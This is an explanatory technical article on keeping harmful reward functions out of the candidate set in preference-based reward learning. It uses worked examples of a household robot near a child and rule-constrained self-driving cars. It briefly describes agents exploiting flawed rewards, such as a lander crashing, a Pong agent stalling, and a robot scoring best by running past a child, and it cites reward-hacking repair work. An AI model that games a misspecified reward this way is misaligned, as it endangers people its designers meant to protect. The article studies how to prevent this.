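# Excluding harmful reward functions from the candidate set in reward learning

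## How comparisons choose among candidate reward functions

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their choices, corrections or demonstrations. It is part of reinforcement learning, where an agent (such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model) adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, such as the score in a video game. Driving through a town has no score, and people are bad at saying how many points a stretch of driving deserves. They are much better at watching two stretches and saying which they liked more.

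A learner picks the reward function that best fits people's comparisons, or assigns probabilities to several. It can only choose from the candidates its designers allowed. Some of these may reward dangerous behaviour, and the comparisons may fail to rule them out or may even fit one of them best. Designers therefore restrict the candidates in advance, or test them and delete the ones that fail. The methods come from robotics, reinforcement learning and alignment theory (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and they share no standard name.

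### Trajectories, reward functions and the candidate set

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one complete drive through an intersection. A reward function assigns each trajectory or outcome a number, which the agent tries to maximize. A comparison is a person's judgement that one of two trajectories is better. The true reward function, if there is one, expresses what the person wants. The candidate set, which many papers call the hypothesis space, contains all the reward functions that the learner can end up with.

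A candidate set may be a short handwritten list, but in robotics it is more often a set of weights. The designer chooses features, which are measurable properties of a trajectory, and defines the reward as their weighted sum, R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ), where ξ is the trajectory, φ(ξ) the list of its feature values and w the list of weights. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, use four features for a simulated car: distance to the closest lane, speed, heading angle and distance to the other vehicle. Each choice of four weights is one candidate. There are infinitely many candidates, but each is a point in a four-dimensional space, and a designer can tell what each weight does. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change how the reward ranks trajectories, so Biyik and colleagues keep the length of w at 1 or below.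 *CRED* (2026), a method for choosing both the questions and the environments in which to ask them, still uses the same form of reward.

The features limit which preferences a candidate reward function can represent. If no feature measures the distance to pedestrians, no choice of weights makes the car avoid them. A later section covers such cases, in which the candidate set lacks the true reward function. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, warn that hand-coded features can misrepresent what users want. They added a feature computed by a neural network, trained it on the same comparisons, and predicted users' choices in a driving scenario better than with the hand-coded features alone. The drawback is that someone must interpret the learned feature to know what it measures.

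A neural network can also replace the weighted sum. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the hypothesis space as the entire parameter space of the reward function, which may be a neural network, so every setting of the parameters is a candidate. There are too many settings to list, and a single parameter seldom has a meaning a person could check.

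Two papers from mid-2017 set the pattern for both continuous forms. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a system generate pairs of simulated drives, choosing each pair so that the answer would rule out as much as possible of the remaining hypothesis space. They observed that the learned reward function depends strongly on the environments and trajectories that come up during training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) fitted neural networks to comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. Earlier work, which they cite from 2012, had learned from comparisons using hand-coded features, but not at this scale. With 700 human answers, their simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the real reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips,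 for which they had no reward function, from 900 answers gathered in less than an hour.

### From an answer to a probability

People answer inconsistently, so a learner needs a rule that says how likely each answer is under each candidate. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B depend on the difference in reward alone:

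P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

With equal rewards, the chance is one half. A lead of 2 makes it 0.88, and a lead of 6 makes it 0.998. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) describes the model as the standard abstraction for training language models on human feedback.

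The probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another depends only on the difference in their rewards, so adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward changes nothing. Doubling every weight leaves the agent's best behaviour the same, but it turns a lead of 2 into a lead of 4 and raises the chance that the person picks the higher-reward trajectory from 0.88 to 0.98. The size of the weights therefore reflects how reliably the person is assumed to answer, while their ratio determines what the agent does.

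The learner starts with a probability for each candidate, called the prior. After an answer, it multiplies each prior probability by the chance of that answer under the candidate, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This is the Bayesian update, and the new probabilities are the posterior. A candidate that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever people answer. Because the Bradley–Terry chance of an answer is never exactly zero, answers alone can make a candidate that started above zero improbable but can't remove it.

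When the candidates form a short list, the update is simple arithmetic. For continuous weights, Biyik and colleagues approximate the posterior with a thousand sampled weight vectors. Sampling is harder when the reward function is a neural network. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) explains that standard Bayesian methods must solve a planning problem for each sample, which is infeasible in high-dimensional tasks, and that the deep methods of the time typically kept a single best-fitting reward function instead. It proposes a way to sample without the planning step. Christiano and colleagues used a method that needs less computation. They trained three networks on different random resamples of the answers, averaged their outputs, and treated disagreement among the three as a sign of uncertainty. They call this a crude approximation and report that using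 it to choose questions made performance worse in some tasks.

### A robot, a child and two routes

A small example shows the update at work. A household robot has to carry a cup across a room in which a child is playing. Its reward is

R = −a·(seconds) − b·(times it passes too close to the child)

and the candidate set is a list of three pairs (a, b): R1 = (1, 0), R2 = (1, 3) and R3 = (1, 20). Each starts with probability 1/3. Suppose that a close pass is dangerous and that the person who answers would never accept one to save time.

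Suppose first that the person compares a safe route of 10 seconds with a safe route of 12 seconds. The faster route scores 2 higher under R1, R2 and R3, because b multiplies zero for both routes. Each candidate therefore gives the answer "the faster one" a probability of 0.88. The update multiplies all three probabilities by 0.88, and rescaling returns them to 1/3 each. Even a thousand such answers would leave the posterior unchanged, including the 1/3 on R1, under which the child does not count at all.

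*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same difficulty with the trolley problem, in which a driver can divert a train from a track with several people on it to a track with fewer. One reward function is consequentialist and depends on how many people are harmed, while another is deontological and penalizes steering harm towards anyone. The two agree in ordinary training situations, where either one track is empty or the train is already heading for the smaller group. They disagree only when both tracks have people on them and the current track has more, which almost never happens by chance. The room, like the question, can hide a difference between reward functions, because, as *CRED* points out, an environment determines which trajectories are possible and which features a person sees. In a room with no child in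 it, for example, b never enters a comparison.

Suppose the person now picks route A, which takes 10 seconds with no close pass, over route B, which takes 4 seconds with one close pass.

| Candidate (a, b) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Chance of the answer "A" | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 = (1, 0) | −10 | −4 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| R2 = (1, 3) | −10 | −7 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| R3 = (1, 20) | −10 | −24 | 0.999999 | 0.952 |

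One answer raises the probability of R3 from 1/3 to about 0.95, and a second identical answer would raise it above 0.99. Biyik and colleagues rank questions by how many bits of information the answer is expected to give about the weights. This question scores 0.83 bits out of a possible 1, and the question about two safe routes scores 0. The robot needs a single reward function to act, and their algorithm returns the posterior mean of the weights, here about (1, 19.2).

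R2's designer did include the child and penalized the close pass, but the penalty is too small. Under R2 the robot still brushes past the child to save six seconds, as it does under R1.

This assumes that the person saw the close pass. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the two options are nearly equal in value from those that are hard because a large difference is difficult to notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both as a small gap in reward. If the child is half hidden behind a sofa in the video and people split evenly between A and B, the best-fitting weights give A and B equal reward, which means b = 6a. The learner then infers that a close pass is as bad as six extra seconds. The answers would look the same if people really held that view.

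Comparisons can also leave a harmful gap in the learned reward function when every answer is correct. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when all the comparisons come from the start of training, before the agent has learned to do anything interesting. In their test on the video game Pong, the answers came from the game's own score, so they contained no human error. The resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. The learned reward function had captured only part of the game, and the agent relied on it in situations that the early clips had not covered.

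### A screen and its two errors

A harmful reward function is a candidate under which the best available behaviour is dangerous in some situation the agent may meet. A screen is any procedure that removes candidates from the set or keeps them out. For the robot, a screen can be the condition that route A earns more than route B, which means −10a > −4a − b, or b > 6a. A designer who imposes this condition removes R1 and R2 before anyone answers a question, and R3 remains. Treating the answer "A" as a strict fact instead of as evidence imposes the same condition, because it divides the plane of weights along the line b = 6a and keeps one side. The question about the two safe routes divides the plane along a = 0, and all three candidates lie on the same side of that line.

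Next the robot moves to a room with a long table in the middle, where the safe route takes 40 seconds and the close pass still takes 4. Under R3 the safe route gets −40 and the dangerous one −24, so the robot passes close to the child. Only the room has changed, and R3 still satisfies the screen by a wide margin. Harm therefore depends on the situation as well as on the reward function, and a designer cannot call R3 safe without saying where the robot will work. For this room the condition would have to be b > 36a. In general, a close pass gets a higher reward than the safe route whenever it saves more than b/a seconds, so for any finite b there is some room where the robot will pass close to the child. A designer can prevent this by giving safety a priority that no finite weight can override, which requires a different form of reward function and is the subject of the next section.

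Asking people about the second room would not help the learner, since all three candidates favour the dangerous route there. If the person picks the safe route, that choice is unlikely under R3 but far less likely under R1 and R2, so the update makes R3 almost certain.

The problem is worse when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the quick route in the first room brings the robot too close to the child with probability q. The route's expected reward under R3 is −4 − 20q, which is higher than −10 whenever q is below 0.3. A robot with R3 would therefore accept up to a 30 percent risk of passing too close to the child in order to save six seconds, and R3 still passes the screen b > 6a.

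Published reward functions have had this fault. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined hand-made reward functions from research on self-driving cars. They compared how each would score a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway and a car that stays parked. Of the nine they could calculate this for, seven gave the crash the higher score. For the other two, they worked out the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally. Even the stricter of these would favor driving in a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk American of 16 or 17. Some researchers defend light crash penalties on the ground that a heavy one teaches an unskilled agent never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can phase the penalty in during training and still give it full weight in the final reward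 function. This seems right, since the agent's lack of skill early in training has no bearing on how bad a crash is.

All eight research teams that explained their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Such tuning can fit the reward function to the test context and leave its effects elsewhere unknown. The condition b > 6a likewise comes from only one context, a single room.

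A screen can wrongly keep a harmful candidate or wrongly remove an acceptable one. It makes the first mistake if it keeps R3 and the robot will work in the room with the long table. If the robot will only ever work in the first room, on the two routes as first described, R3 is acceptable, and a designer who requires b > 36a removes it unnecessarily and leaves the list empty. Adding candidates with much larger penalties refills the list, but they can make the robot harmless but too cautious to be useful. With weights of (1, 1,000,000), the robot would take a 15-minute detour to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of a close pass.

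Human mistakes produce wrong removals as well. The basic method of Xie and colleagues treats each answer as a strict fact and deletes every candidate that contradicts it. They prove that a single false answer then deletes the true reward function, and that no later answer brings it back. In the example, a person who presses the wrong button and picks B eliminates R3 and leaves the two candidates that endanger the child. (Their full method lets a candidate survive a limited number of contradictions in each batch of answers.)

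The Bayesian update is less severe, but the same slip still lowers R3's probability from 1/3 to about four in ten million, because the Bradley–Terry model treats a wrong answer across a gap of 14 as nearly impossible. The person would then need to answer correctly five times before R3 led again. Christiano and colleagues reduce this penalty by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, however large the gap. Under that assumption, the slip leaves R3 at about 0.026, and two correct answers put it back in the lead. But the assumption also weakens the effect of correct answers, so harmful candidates take longer to rule out. The first answer "A" now raises R3 to 0.87 instead of 0.95, and the two harmful candidates keep nearly three times as much combined probability.

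With only three pairs of numbers, a designer can work through all of this by hand and adjust the threshold until the balance looks right. When the candidates are settings of a neural network, no parameter corresponds to b, so a condition such as b > 6a cannot be applied. The designer has to build the restriction into the form of the reward function from the start, or judge candidates by the behaviour they lead to.

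## Writing safety rules into the form of the reward function

If a reward function puts a finite penalty on a dangerous act, the agent will commit the act whenever the gain is large enough, as the household robot did once its detour grew to 40 seconds. A designer can respond by narrowing the range of the weights, or by choosing a form of reward function that never ranks a rule-breaking trajectory above a rule-following one, whatever the weights. The second option lets the learner use whichever weights best fit the comparisons, because the ranking of safe above unsafe no longer depends on them.

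### Limits on weights and strict priorities

Suppose a self-driving car's reward is −a·(minutes) − b·(red lights run), with a > 0. A sign limit, b > 0, removes every candidate that treats running a light as harmless or good, but it keeps candidates with b so small that the car runs a light to save a few seconds. A ratio limit removes many of those too, but it has the same problem as the robot's ratio limit in the room with the long table. The limit b > 3a is enough only if running a light never saves more than 3 minutes, and a signal can stay red for longer.

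A strict priority ordering needs no such figure. It ranks trajectories as a dictionary ranks words, first by red lights run and then, only in case of a tie, by minutes. No finite b does this for trips of every length, but a different formula does:

R = −(red lights run) + 1/(1 + minutes)

The time term stays below 1 for any real trip, so it can never make up for running a red light. A 20-minute trip with no violation scores 0.05, and a 10-minute trip with one violation scores −0.91. Comparisons can still shape the lower term, which might include comfort or fuel, as long as its range stays below 1.

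One drawback of strictness is that if a signal sticks on red, the car waits until someone repairs it. When outcomes are uncertain, the car also trades risk against time, as the household robot did. A car that maximizes the average of R accepts a risk of about 4 percent of running a light to cut a trip from 20 minutes to 10. If the designer instead ranks routes by the probability of a violation, the car takes an hour's detour to reduce a risk of one in a million to nine in ten million. Travel time almost never affects the choice, because two routes almost never carry exactly the same risk. A more workable design makes the top level a pass-or-fail test and uses preferences to rank the trajectories that pass.

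### Turning a traffic rule into a number

Signal Temporal Logic supplies such a test for rules more complicated than a count of red lights. It is a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time, such as position and speed. Its basic conditions are inequalities, for example "the distance to the pedestrian is at least 2 metres", and it joins them with "and", "or", "not", "always", "eventually" and "until". Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, write the rule for a stop sign in this language. In words it runs:

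eventually always (the car is before the sign and its speed is 0), and always (its speed is at least 0)

"Eventually always" means from some moment onwards.

Each trajectory gets a number, called its robustness, which measures by how much it satisfies or breaks the rule. Suppose a car must always stay at least 2 metres from a pedestrian, and it passes at distances of 6, 4, 3 and 5 metres. Its margins are 4, 2, 1 and 3. "Always" takes the smallest margin, so the robustness is 1. If the car's closest distance had been 1.5 metres, the robustness would be −0.5. "And" also takes the minimum, over the conditions it joins. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum, and "not" reverses the sign. A positive robustness means that the trajectory follows the rule, and a negative one means that it breaks the rule. A robustness of zero does not determine which.

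This number alone gives everyone the same ranking. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, attached a positive weight to each part of a formula, and to each moment in time, so that a designer could express which parts matter more. In their version the designer supplies the weights. Karagulle and colleagues observe that ordinary users would find that hard, and so they learn the weights from comparisons. For a rule made of two conditions, their weighted robustness is

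r = min(w₁·m₁, w₂·m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the margins and w₁ and w₂ the weights. "Always" likewise takes the minimum over time of each moment's margin multiplied by that moment's weight. The candidate set then consists of one formula with every possible choice of positive weights. As with a weighted sum, rescaling the outermost weights together leaves the ranking unchanged, and the paper proves that a search over weights between 0 and 1 misses no achievable ranking of the compared pairs.

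### Why positive weights cannot reverse the order

The proof works outwards from the innermost conditions. A basic condition has no weight, so its margin is the same with or without weighting. At an "and" or an "always", multiplying by positive weights changes the sizes of the numbers but not their signs, and the minimum is positive exactly when all of them are. At an "or" or an "eventually", the maximum is positive exactly when at least one of them is. "Not" flips the sign in both versions. The weighted formula therefore has the same sign as the unweighted one, so a trajectory scores above zero if it satisfies the formula with a positive margin and below zero if it breaks it.

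Suppose one trajectory has margins (2, 1) and another has (5, −0.5). Under any positive weights, the first scores min(2w₁, w₂), which is positive, and the second scores −0.5w₂, which is negative. With weights (100, 0.01), for example, the scores are 0.01 and −0.005. A weighted sum of the same margins can rank the second trajectory higher, even though it breaks the second rule. With both weights equal to 1, the sums are 3 and 4.5, because the second trajectory's large margin on the first rule outweighs the violation. To rank this pair correctly, the designer would need w₂ > 2w₁, which is again a limit on the ratio of the weights and would have to change with the margins.

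The candidate set therefore contains no reward function that ranks a violation above compliance. If a person prefers the rule-breaking trajectory in some pair, no choice of weights can fit that answer, so the learner looks for weights that fit as many of the other answers as possible.

### What people's answers added

Karagulle and colleagues tested the method in a pilot study with eight participants and two simulated scenarios, the stop sign and a pedestrian on a crossing. For each scenario, they simulated 100 trajectories that follow the rule and formed 50 pairs, leaving out pairs too similar to tell apart. For each participant, they split the 50 pairs at random ten times, each time learning from the answers on 35 pairs and predicting the answers on the other 15. In the random-sampling version, the learner draws 1,000 sets of weights and keeps the set that agrees with the most answers.

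They compared it with two standard methods. One fitted a weighted sum of features with the Bradley–Terry model. The other trained a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns a boundary between two classes, here pairs in the preferred order and pairs in the reverse order. Both used six features: five that summarize the frequencies in the car's motion, and the unweighted robustness of the rule.

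A separate safety test, based on one participant's answers, measured how often each method preferred a car that followed the rule when approaching the stop sign over one that broke it. The methods first learned from 50 pairs in which both cars followed the rule, and were tested on 100 mixed pairs, in which only one car did. They then learned from the original 50 pairs plus 50 of the mixed pairs, and were tested on the other 50.

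| Method | Stop sign, unseen pairs | Pedestrian, unseen pairs | Safety test, trained on safe pairs only | Safety test, violating examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted robustness (random sampling) | 77.0% | 91.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Bradley–Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% | 40% | 87% |
| SVM | 76.7% | 88.7% | 31% | 100% |

The study had eight people and the accuracy gaps were at most 3 points, so the results suggest only that restricting the form did not make predictions worse. A second version of the method, which adjusts the weights by gradient steps, reached 72.4 percent accuracy on the stop sign but was too slow to use on the pedestrian rule.

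The method's 100 percent score in the safety test follows from the proof, so a lower score would have indicated a programming error. The other methods' results are more informative. After training only on safe choices, both picked the lawful car less than half the time, even though the robustness of the rule was one of their features. Because the safe pairs contained no violations, the methods couldn't learn how much a negative robustness value should count. Adding examples of violations fixed most of the problem, but designers often can't collect them on real roads, and simulated ones may be unrealistic. The SVM's perfect score also covers only 50 pairs from one simulator, so it could still fail on several percent of other pairs of the same kind.

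Participants found even 50 questions tiring. A follow-up by Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), replaced the reward in the Bradley–Terry model with weighted robustness and had the system choose the most informative question each time. With simulated users, the median number of questions fell to 10, from about 25 with random questions. Eleven people in a driving simulator then compared drives recorded by professional racing drivers, answering at most 12 questions per scenario. The learned weights agreed with 94 percent of those answers and with 79 percent of the answers to three further questions. Every drive in the study followed the rule, so the study measured how well the method captures taste but did not test safety.

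### Where the guarantee stops

Some rules need adjustment before the score can rank the behaviors that satisfy them. "Speed equals 0" has no positive margin, so every lawful stop scores zero. Karagulle and colleagues replace the condition with a yes-or-no signal worth plus infinity if the car stops and minus infinity if it doesn't, so that the other parts of the formula rank the lawful stops. A car that rolls past the stop sign at walking pace then gets the same score, minus infinity, as one that passes it at full speed.

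The gradient version also risks ranking a trajectory that breaks a rule above one that breaks none, because it replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations. Mehdipour and colleagues give a common one for the minimum, −(1/β)·ln(Σ exp(−βx)), which approaches the true minimum as β grows. With β = 1, a lawful trajectory with margins (0.5, 0.5) scores −0.19, while one that breaks a rule, with margins (5, −0.1), scores higher, at −0.11. Karagulle and colleagues set β to ten billion, which makes the error negligible, and warn that the guarantee may no longer hold if β is lowered to help the search.

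The guarantee can fail when scores are averaged, even if the minimum is exact, because the proof compares finished trajectories, not actions with uncertain outcomes. With both weights at 1, a manoeuvre that scores 4 nine times out of ten and −0.5 otherwise averages 3.55, so it ranks above a manoeuvre that always scores 1. A planner that maximizes average robustness therefore needs a separate limit on the probability of a violation.

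#### Harms outside the formula

The guarantee covers only the harms that the designer wrote into the formula. In the first study's pedestrian rule, the restrictions on the car apply only while a yes-or-no signal indicates that a pedestrian is present. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the car satisfies the rule at any speed. The formula also does not cover cyclists on the crossing.

The follow-up study mentions a speed limit in its description of a motorway overtaking scenario, but the printed formula requires only a safe distance and some conditions on relative position and relative speed. The simulator may have enforced the limit in another way. On its own, the formula lets a car overtake at twice the limit, and the extra speed increases one of the margins.

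#### Users who disagree with the rule

The car makes full stops even if the passenger prefers rolling stops. Karagulle and colleagues intend this, and give the rolling stop as an example of why preferences alone are unsafe. A passenger's taste is a weak reason to relax the rule, since others at the junction are also at risk. But the same mechanism can wrongly overrule a passenger, for example one who wants the car to cross a lane marking to give a cyclist more room when the formula forbids leaving the lane.

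The follow-up paper argues that people are less likely to switch off a self-driving system that suits them, which would make personalization itself a safety measure. A car that keeps overruling its owner to enforce safety rules may lose that benefit. Neither study showed participants rule-breaking trajectories, so neither measured how they would react.

#### When every trajectory breaks a rule

Mehdipour and colleagues describe a car that must reach a goal within seven time steps, stay in its lane and avoid a blocked stretch of road. Because the blockage is in its lane, no trajectory meets all three conditions, and the weights determine which violation is least bad. Arriving on time has the same formal standing as avoiding the blockage, so under some weights, driving through the blocked area ranks above arriving late.

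Requiring positive weights does not determine which of two violations ranks higher. If two trajectories have margins of (−1, 3) and (3, −5), their scores are −w₁ and −5w₂. Equal weights favour the first trajectory (−1 against −5 when both weights are 1), but weights of (10, 1) favour the second (−5 against −10).

Weights learned from people's answers can make this worse. Suppose a passenger cares most about distance from pedestrians, and the learned weights are 0.2 for the pedestrian margin and 1 for the lane margin. This works as intended among lawful trajectories, because the score is the smallest weighted margin and a low weight makes the pedestrian margin the smallest more often. But if the car must break one of the two rules by 1 unit, coming too close to the pedestrian scores −0.2 and leaving the lane scores −1, so the rule the passenger cares about most carries the smaller penalty.

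Mehdipour and colleagues' original formula avoids the reversal by multiplying a broken condition by its share of the total weight and a satisfied one by 1 minus that share, so an important condition dominates in both cases. Karagulle and colleagues use the simpler product. Their participants compared only lawful trajectories, so the answers could not have exposed the problem. Designers who use the simpler form should set the order of violations separately.

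### Placing the guarantee in the controller

*Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (Cosner, Tucker and colleagues, 2022) restricts what the robot can do and leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged. It uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit of safety. For a four-legged robot walking among obstacles, h is roughly the distance to the obstacle minus the radii of robot and obstacle, with a correction for the robot's heading. A filter between the planner and the legs checks each command and, if it would make h fall faster than α·h, changes it just enough to prevent that. With α = 2, the robot may approach an obstacle at up to 1 metre per second when h is 0.5 metres, but only up to 0.2 metres per second when h is 0.1 metres.

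Such a filter works whatever the planner is trying to achieve, so in principle it also restrains a planner with a harmful reward function. But a robot's legs do not follow commands exactly, and its cameras misplace obstacles. Cosner and colleagues therefore add three more parameters that tighten the filter's condition, and prove that large enough values keep the robot within a stated distance of the safe region. When they estimated those values for the worst case, the simulated robot stayed safe but failed to make progress towards its goal.

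They then let a person choose the parameters. In each round the robot tried three settings, and the person compared the results and labelled them safe or unsafe. The extended version of the paper, *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (2021), reports 30 rounds in simulation, seven in a laboratory and three outdoors on grass. The robot learned to walk between the obstacles, with what the paper calls "only minor safety violations" in simulation.

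The drawback is that, by the team's own estimate, the theorem covered none of the settings that the person could choose. The search covered 13,310 combinations, and in all of them one of the parameters that guard against measurement error was at most 0.05, while the worst-case estimate for that parameter was 0.485. After the laboratory rounds, the preferred value was 0. *POLAR* (2022), which describes a software toolbox for this kind of learning, presents the experiment as tuning a controller while preserving its safety guarantees. Cosner and colleagues more accurately describe it as relaxing the requirements of a provably safe controller. They argue that every positive setting still gives some protection, so an unsafe setting is undesirable but not catastrophic. This argument is reasonable for a small robot walking at 0.3 metres per second, but it would be much weaker for a car.

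With weighted robustness, people's answers can't rank a trajectory that breaks the rules above one that follows them, but a poor planner can still carry out a violation. The tuned filter protects the robot at every step, and people's answers determine how strong that protection is. A designer could combine the two designs by fixing the filter at settings that the proof covers and learning preferences only over the behavior it allows, provided that those settings leave the robot able to move.

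### Who writes the formula

Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, make the weights easier to learn by replacing random sampling with an exact optimization method. They discard the parts of each calculation that cannot affect its result, then take logarithms, which turn products of weights into sums that standard solvers can handle. In a navigation task with five compared pairs, reversing one answer changed the robot's path. They conclude that safety constraints "are never violated", whatever the learned weights. This claim is too strong because the proof covers only how trajectories are ranked. A trajectory that satisfies the constraints must still exist, and the planner must find it.

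A second experiment shows how much predictive accuracy depends on the formula. The team learned to rank Formula 1 drivers from three years of races at Monza and predicted the order of the 2025 race. With cars that failed to start or finish included, the full formula ordered 85.3 percent of pairs correctly. Removing its condition on lap times improved the fit to the earlier races from 85.3 to 90.2 percent but lowered accuracy on the 2025 race to about 65 percent. The missing condition could not be detected from the fit to past comparisons alone.

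Karagulle and colleagues say the main limit of their method is that it needs an expert who can write such formulas. They suggest that language models might translate rules from ordinary language into formulas. A translation error would be hard to notice afterwards, because the proof applies equally to a wrong formula, and every set of weights would then rank trajectories by the wrong rule. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) addresses the related problem of learning which formulas a person prefers.

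## Checking candidates by reading them and simulating their behaviour

A designer who has no formula for a danger, or suspects the formula is wrong, can judge a candidate reward function by the behaviour it leads to. The designer works out which behaviour earns the most reward under the candidate, inspects that behaviour for harm, and then rejects, repairs or keeps the candidate. For the household robot and its three pairs of weights, this takes a few minutes of arithmetic per room.

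Each step takes more work when the reward function is a neural network. Finding the best behaviour usually means training an agent. In a traffic simulation used in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), training one agent took 100 iterations on batches of 80,000 samples, even after the team had reduced the training to save time. People then have to look at the results. Bewley and Lecue (2022) estimate in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* that 600 comparisons in simple simulated tasks take about an hour of human time. Every repair changes the reward function, so the designer has to train an agent and inspect the results again.

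Rejecting a single setting of a network achieves little, because countless neighbouring settings reward almost the same behaviour. Most methods therefore turn each fault into a new label or comparison, which counts against all the settings that share the fault. (Comparisons can also prune a set without any simulation, as the next section explains.)

### Reading a reward function

The check that takes the least work is to read the candidate, if its form allows that. Bewley and Lecue learn reward functions as decision trees. Each branching point tests one quantity against a threshold, such as whether the distance to the goal is at least 1.16, and each path ends in a leaf with a fixed reward per time step. The learner splits a leaf where that improves the fit to people's comparisons, then prunes the tree, with a penalty for every leaf it keeps. The tree for one maze task needed only nine leaves.

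In another task, a simulated car had to drive to a goal, and the comparisons came from a survey of 62 people. Some of the resulting drives reached the goal, but in others the car made no move towards it. The cause was visible in the tree. Its first branches correctly gave the highest reward for being near the goal, but branches further down penalized leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of the starting point and rewarded facing away from the goal. The car had always started facing right, and most successful drives in the data went straight ahead, so the learner had treated features that often accompanied success as part of success itself. Bewley and Lecue already knew that the car misbehaved when they read the tree, but a reader who didn't know might still have noticed that it rewarded facing the wrong way.

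Other faults look harmless when you read the tree. In a lunar landing game, one tree gave high reward for being close to the ground, regardless of the speed of descent. The agent crashed into the surface, even though the reward seems reasonable for a landing task. In a second run, the participant gave answers over a longer stretch of the agent's training. The new tree penalized fast descent, and the agent landed softly.

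A small tree for the household robot shows how reading can mislead. Suppose each step within a metre of the child costs 5, each step at the destination earns 1, and every other step earns nothing. A reader would probably approve. Over 60 steps, the totals are:

| Behaviour | Steps near the child | Steps at the destination | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the detour | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Walk straight past the child | 2 | 56 | 46 |
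| Run straight past the child | 1 | 58 | 53 |

With the penalty, walking past the child scores worse than the detour, but running past scores best, because a fast robot spends less time near the child. A reader will notice this only if they think of running. Nothing in a tree shows that it leaves out a quantity, such as the robot's speed.

The designer can compute the behaviour instead of imagining it, but must then choose which situations to compute it for. Value alignment verification, which Daniel Brown and colleagues proposed in 2021, tests an agent in a short list of situations, chosen so that an agent that decides correctly in all of them must have acceptable weights. For the robot with weights a and b, one situation is enough. If it takes the safe route in the room with the long table, then b > 36a, which implies b > 6a, so there is no need to test it in the first room as well. This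 reasoning assumes that the designer knows the features and that the robot always takes the route with the highest reward. If the robot's reward included a third term, it could pass because of that term instead.

### Asking about behaviour before it happens

If people can label only what an agent has already done, a robot must drive into a ditch before anyone can mark the ditch as dangerous. Reddy and colleagues designed a method called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization) to avoid this. They first train a model to predict how actions change the situation, using recorded behaviour such as random movements. They then use this model to search for hypothetical trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and their average serves as the reward function. The cycle repeats until the person is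 satisfied, and an agent acts on the learned reward only after that.

The search looks for the trajectory τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ·log p(τ)

where J measures how useful the trajectory would be as a question, p(τ) is its probability under the learned model, and λ sets how much realism counts. ReQueST uses four versions of J in turn. The examples come from a car-racing game in which the car should stay on the road.

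| What J maximizes | Purpose | Typical result in the racing game |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the networks | Settle unclear cases | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted reward | Expose behaviour that the networks overrate | The car follows the road round a bend |
| Negative predicted reward | Add examples of unsafe behaviour | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
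| Difference from earlier trajectories | Cover behaviour nobody has labelled | The car stands still |

Maximizing predicted reward is a small version of the test loop, because it computes the behaviour the current candidate favours and shows it to a person. This exposed an error in the team's navigation task, in which a point moves across a square map. The networks started with a few demonstrations that moved up and to the right, from ordinary ground into a goal region. They extrapolated that moving further in that direction was even better, so the first reward-maximizing trajectories ended in the far corner, well past the goal. Labelling that corner neutral corrected the error before any agent could act on it.

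The same map contained a trap near the far corner. During training, the agent started in the opposite corner, close to the goal, so it could get there without going near the trap. In the final test, it started beside the trap and had to go around it. ReQueST's reward function correctly classified every unsafe state in the test data, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that collected labels only on trajectories from the training environment detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time.

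ReQueST's agent avoided the trap more easily than it finished the task. A chart in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), an account for general readers, shows the agent reaching the goal in roughly 60 to 80 percent of runs. A program that knew the correct answers supplied all the labels, so the experiments do not show how well people would judge hypothetical trajectories.

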